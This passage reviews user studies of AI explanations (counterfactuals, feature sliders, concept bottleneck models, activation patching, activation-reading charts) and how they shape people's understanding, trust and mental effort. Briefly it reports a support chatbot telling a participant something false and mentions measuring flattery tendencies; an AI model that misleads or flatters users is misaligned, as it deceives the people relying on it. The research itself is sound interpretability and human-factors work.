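The counterfactual group predicted the app's decisions significantly better than the control group. It wasn't significantly more accurate than the causal group, but it reported much more trust. Trust didn't match understanding, since the causal group had the lowest trust but was slightly more accurate than the control group. Warren and colleagues worry about explanations that make people feel better about a system without teaching them how it works. Their experiment couldn't show whether the trust was deserved, because they treated the app's decisions as correct throughout.

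Showing people more alternatives doesn't always help. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested explanations that show the output staying the same when only irrelevant features change. People understood the model better with these than with counterfactual explanations or no explanation, but did worse when they received both kinds together. Both kinds may have been too much to keep in mind, although the groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the model's behavior.

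In another experiment, a wider range of alternatives seemed to help. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, had 236 people estimate Dutch house prices with a model's help. One group saw only the model's predictions, and another also saw an importance score for each feature. A third group saw a point counterfactual, which gives one set of changes to the house that would lower the predicted price by €50,000. The last group saw an interval counterfactual, which gives a range of values for each feature instead of a single value.

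Only the interval group estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. It was also the only group that chose significantly more often to let the AI make the estimate. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features. Completion times did not differ significantly, with the interval group taking about 25 minutes and the group without explanations taking 24.

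Röber and colleagues conclude that interval explanations are superior, but the differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant. The point group's advantage over the group without explanations on price estimates was also close to significant (p = 0.079). The study measured understanding mostly by how well participants estimated a price while looking at the AI's prediction. When participants had to predict the AI's output, no group did significantly better than another.

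Participants in this experiment usually made larger errors on their own than when they let the AI decide, so relying on it more was probably sensible on average. But the researchers did not vary the AI's accuracy, which they say is necessary to test whether trust is well placed.

### Lower effort with an explanation

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) found that counterfactual explanations made a task less tiring, which suggests that thinking about alternatives doesn't always add to mental effort. They showed 70 people videos of a simulated robot that failed to make coffee because someone had moved, removed or blocked an object. Everyone also saw four snapshots from each video. For 37 of the participants, each snapshot came with a generated image of what the surroundings should have looked like for the robot to do the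 right thing.

The participants picked an object and a description of what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing both correctly. Those with the extra images were right 65% of the time, and the others 27% of the time. Those with the images also reported a significantly lower load on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about the demands of a task. Both groups took about the same time per video (3.55 minutes with the extra images and 3.68 without).

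A second possibility therefore doesn't always make things harder. Comparing two images takes some effort, but it can save people the greater effort of searching for the cause. A more careful claim would be that a counterfactual explanation takes more effort than an equally informative one that describes only what happened. Singh and colleagues compared their explanations with no explanation, and their images came close to showing the answer. They also changed only the robot's surroundings, not its neural network, so participants didn't have to relate one network to another.

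The group with the images also reported more trust, even though everyone had just watched the robot fail four times and Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained it to cope badly with changes. Knowing why the robot fails could help people decide when to rely on it, but a higher overall trust score doesn't show that they had learned to do so.

### When people change the network themselves

Few user studies involve changes inside a network. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers who were investigating mistakes by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In one task, words written on an image misled the model. In the other, it labelled a woman with a lower-status job than a man in a similar picture.

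The participants first saw a list of features from a sparse autoencoder, ranked by their estimated influence on the prediction. They then got a slider for each feature, which changed its activation from a to

a′ = a(1 + m)

where m runs from −1, which removes the feature, to 1, which doubles it. All eight corrected both mistakes. Before they had the sliders, two expressed strong trust in the explanations because these seemed plausible and coherent. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model had responded to their changes.

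Seeing how a model responds to a change is better evidence for an explanation than plausibility, but it is evidence about the changed model rather than the original. Three participants worried that changing one feature might affect others, and three said that correcting one image didn't show that the correction would work elsewhere. Participants also didn't need an explanation to make a successful correction. One fixed the mistake caused by the written words on the fourth attempt, without having identified the problem or the feature responsible.

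Only one of the eight people understood what the slider did. Four thought it adjusted the model's weights, and another thought it fine-tuned the model. These five had made the change themselves but misunderstood which network they were looking at. Someone who thinks the weights have changed may believe the correction is permanent, when it lasts only for that run.

The interviews can't show that the sliders caused the shift in trust, because everyone did the tasks in the same order and gained experience along the way. Eight people are also too few to estimate how common these misunderstandings are. The participants were experts, so a general reader would probably find the distinction between activations and weights at least as difficult.

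### Doctors and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people can name, such as whether a patch of skin is scaly, and then base their answer on those concepts alone. A user can move a slider to change a concept's value and see the new answer. The slider changes a value inside the model, but one designed for people to read.

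In one study, 12 people with expertise in skin disease each diagnosed ten images using such a model, which was right on 70% of them. They agreed with the model 81.8% of the time when they left the sliders alone, and with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they used them. Furby and colleagues conclude that intervening helped people adjust their trust to the model's accuracy.

However, these percentages compare cases (72 of 88 diagnoses and 21 of 32), not two groups of doctors. The doctors chose when to use the sliders, and may have done so mainly when they already doubted the model. A rate close to 70% also doesn't show that they rejected the right diagnoses. Doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who never did.

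In the other study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. Some had an accurate model, and others had one the researchers made less accurate. When players used the sliders, their moves agreed with the model 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% when they did not. They did not play significantly better, which Furby and colleagues see as a sign of too much trust.

But a move counted as agreement if it matched any of the model's suggestions, including those it made after the player had moved a slider. Agreement with the original suggestion was 76.7%, almost the same as when players left the sliders alone, so the increase came from agreement with the *altered* model. Players who used the sliders often saw more than one suggestion, which gave them more chances to match one. The increase therefore doesn't show that intervening made people trust the original model more. Researchers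 can easily mix up the two versions of a model when they measure trust.

Seeing the concepts without being able to change them had a clearer benefit. Players who saw them made significantly better moves than players who saw only the model's advice (p = 0.042). With the accurate model, for instance, 91.0% of their moves were right, compared with 84.6% for players who saw only the advice. Intervening also took work, as players who used the sliders made about four changes per move. Furby and colleagues did not measure mental effort directly, but they recommend that models present their reasoning without making people search for it.

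### Patching for beginners

Lincroft and colleagues did measure it in a November 2026 study of activation patching. Their tool, PatchLens, uses the logit lens to show a language model's activations as a grid of words. Users can patch an activation by dragging its cell from one prompt's grid to another's. The researchers compared 32 beginners who used PatchLens with 29 who used Transformer Explainer, an interactive guide to the parts of a transformer.

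The PatchLens group reported less mental demand, with a median of 7 out of 10 compared with 8 (p = 0.009). This is further evidence that interventions aren't always harder to follow. But PatchLens combines patching with guided exercises and the logit lens, which is observational. The researchers didn't measure the demand of each separately, so patching might still have been the hard part. One participant spent a long time on the drag-and-drop patching and doubted that it had worked.

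Lower demand also didn't mean better understanding. The PatchLens group answered 7.44 of 13 questions correctly on average, compared with 8.66 for the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the study rules out all but a very small advantage for PatchLens. Even so, the PatchLens group rated its own understanding slightly higher (3.45 out of 5, versus 3.30).

Lincroft and colleagues didn't ask about trust in this study, but they had in an earlier workshop, where 13 philosophy students used the logit lens. Several students had no opinion of the technique or said they trusted it because of their conversations with the instructors, not because of its output. People who can't evaluate a result may trust whoever shows it to them.

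### Trust also rises without an intervention

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) tested an interface that reads a model's activations without changing them. The researchers asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that gives emotional support. Before chatting with it, about half of them saw a chart of the personality traits that the model's activations predicted, such as empathy or a tendency to flatter. The researchers had found a direction for each trait by comparing activations under opposite instructions.

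After the chat, people who had seen the chart reported more trust in the chatbot than those who had not (5.60 versus 5.13 out of 7, p = 0.042), but they were no more confident that they could predict its unintended behaviour. They rated the chart as very helpful, though they revised their instructions about as often as the others and ended up with similar chatbots. Similarly, in Karvonen and colleagues' CHIVE experiment, AI agents changed their forecasts in response to activation readings, but the forecasts did not improve.

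The rise in trust is uncertain. Trust was the only one of the questionnaire's seven outcomes that differed significantly between the groups, and the change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ. Even if the effect is real, there was no sign that people became better at judging when to trust the chatbot. Observational explanations therefore don't avoid the problem of unearned trust. Readers of the chart have only one network to think about, but they can still mistake a measurement of its activations for a reliable forecast of its behaviour. The chart's evidence was weak for some traits, particularly the tendency to make things up.

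One participant used the chart in a way that would justify trusting or distrusting the chatbot. They had asked for honesty and saw that the chart gave it little weight, and the chatbot then told them something false. A single case proves little, but researchers could count how often an explanation leads people to expect a failure that then happens.

### Telling readers that the network was altered

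We found no study comparing readers who know an explanation comes from an altered network with readers who don't, though one may exist. PatchLens comes closest to showing readers that the network was altered. It displays the patched run in a separate grid below the two original runs, with one colour for the inserted activation and another for the later cells that changed. But everyone who used PatchLens saw this display, so the study can't show what difference it made. The interviews about steering suggest that a display may not be enough, since people can know they changed something and still misunderstand what they changed.

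Researchers could test this with networks like Liu and Chen's, where the researchers know whether a patch worked through the genuine mechanism or a planted pathway. They could show every reader both kinds of result, but tell only half the readers that the network was altered and may not work this way in ordinary use. All the readers would then predict what the original network does on ordinary prompts, say how confident they are, and rate their mental effort.

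If the warning lowered confidence in both kinds of result equally, readers would trust the results less without getting better at judging which ones deserve trust. That seems likely for a general warning, because it gives readers no way to tell the two kinds apart. They might do better with information about each result, such as how much of the effect remains in Liu and Chen's clamping test. Lincroft and colleagues argue that a caveat has to appear next to the result it qualifies, because people won't connect the two if they read them separately.
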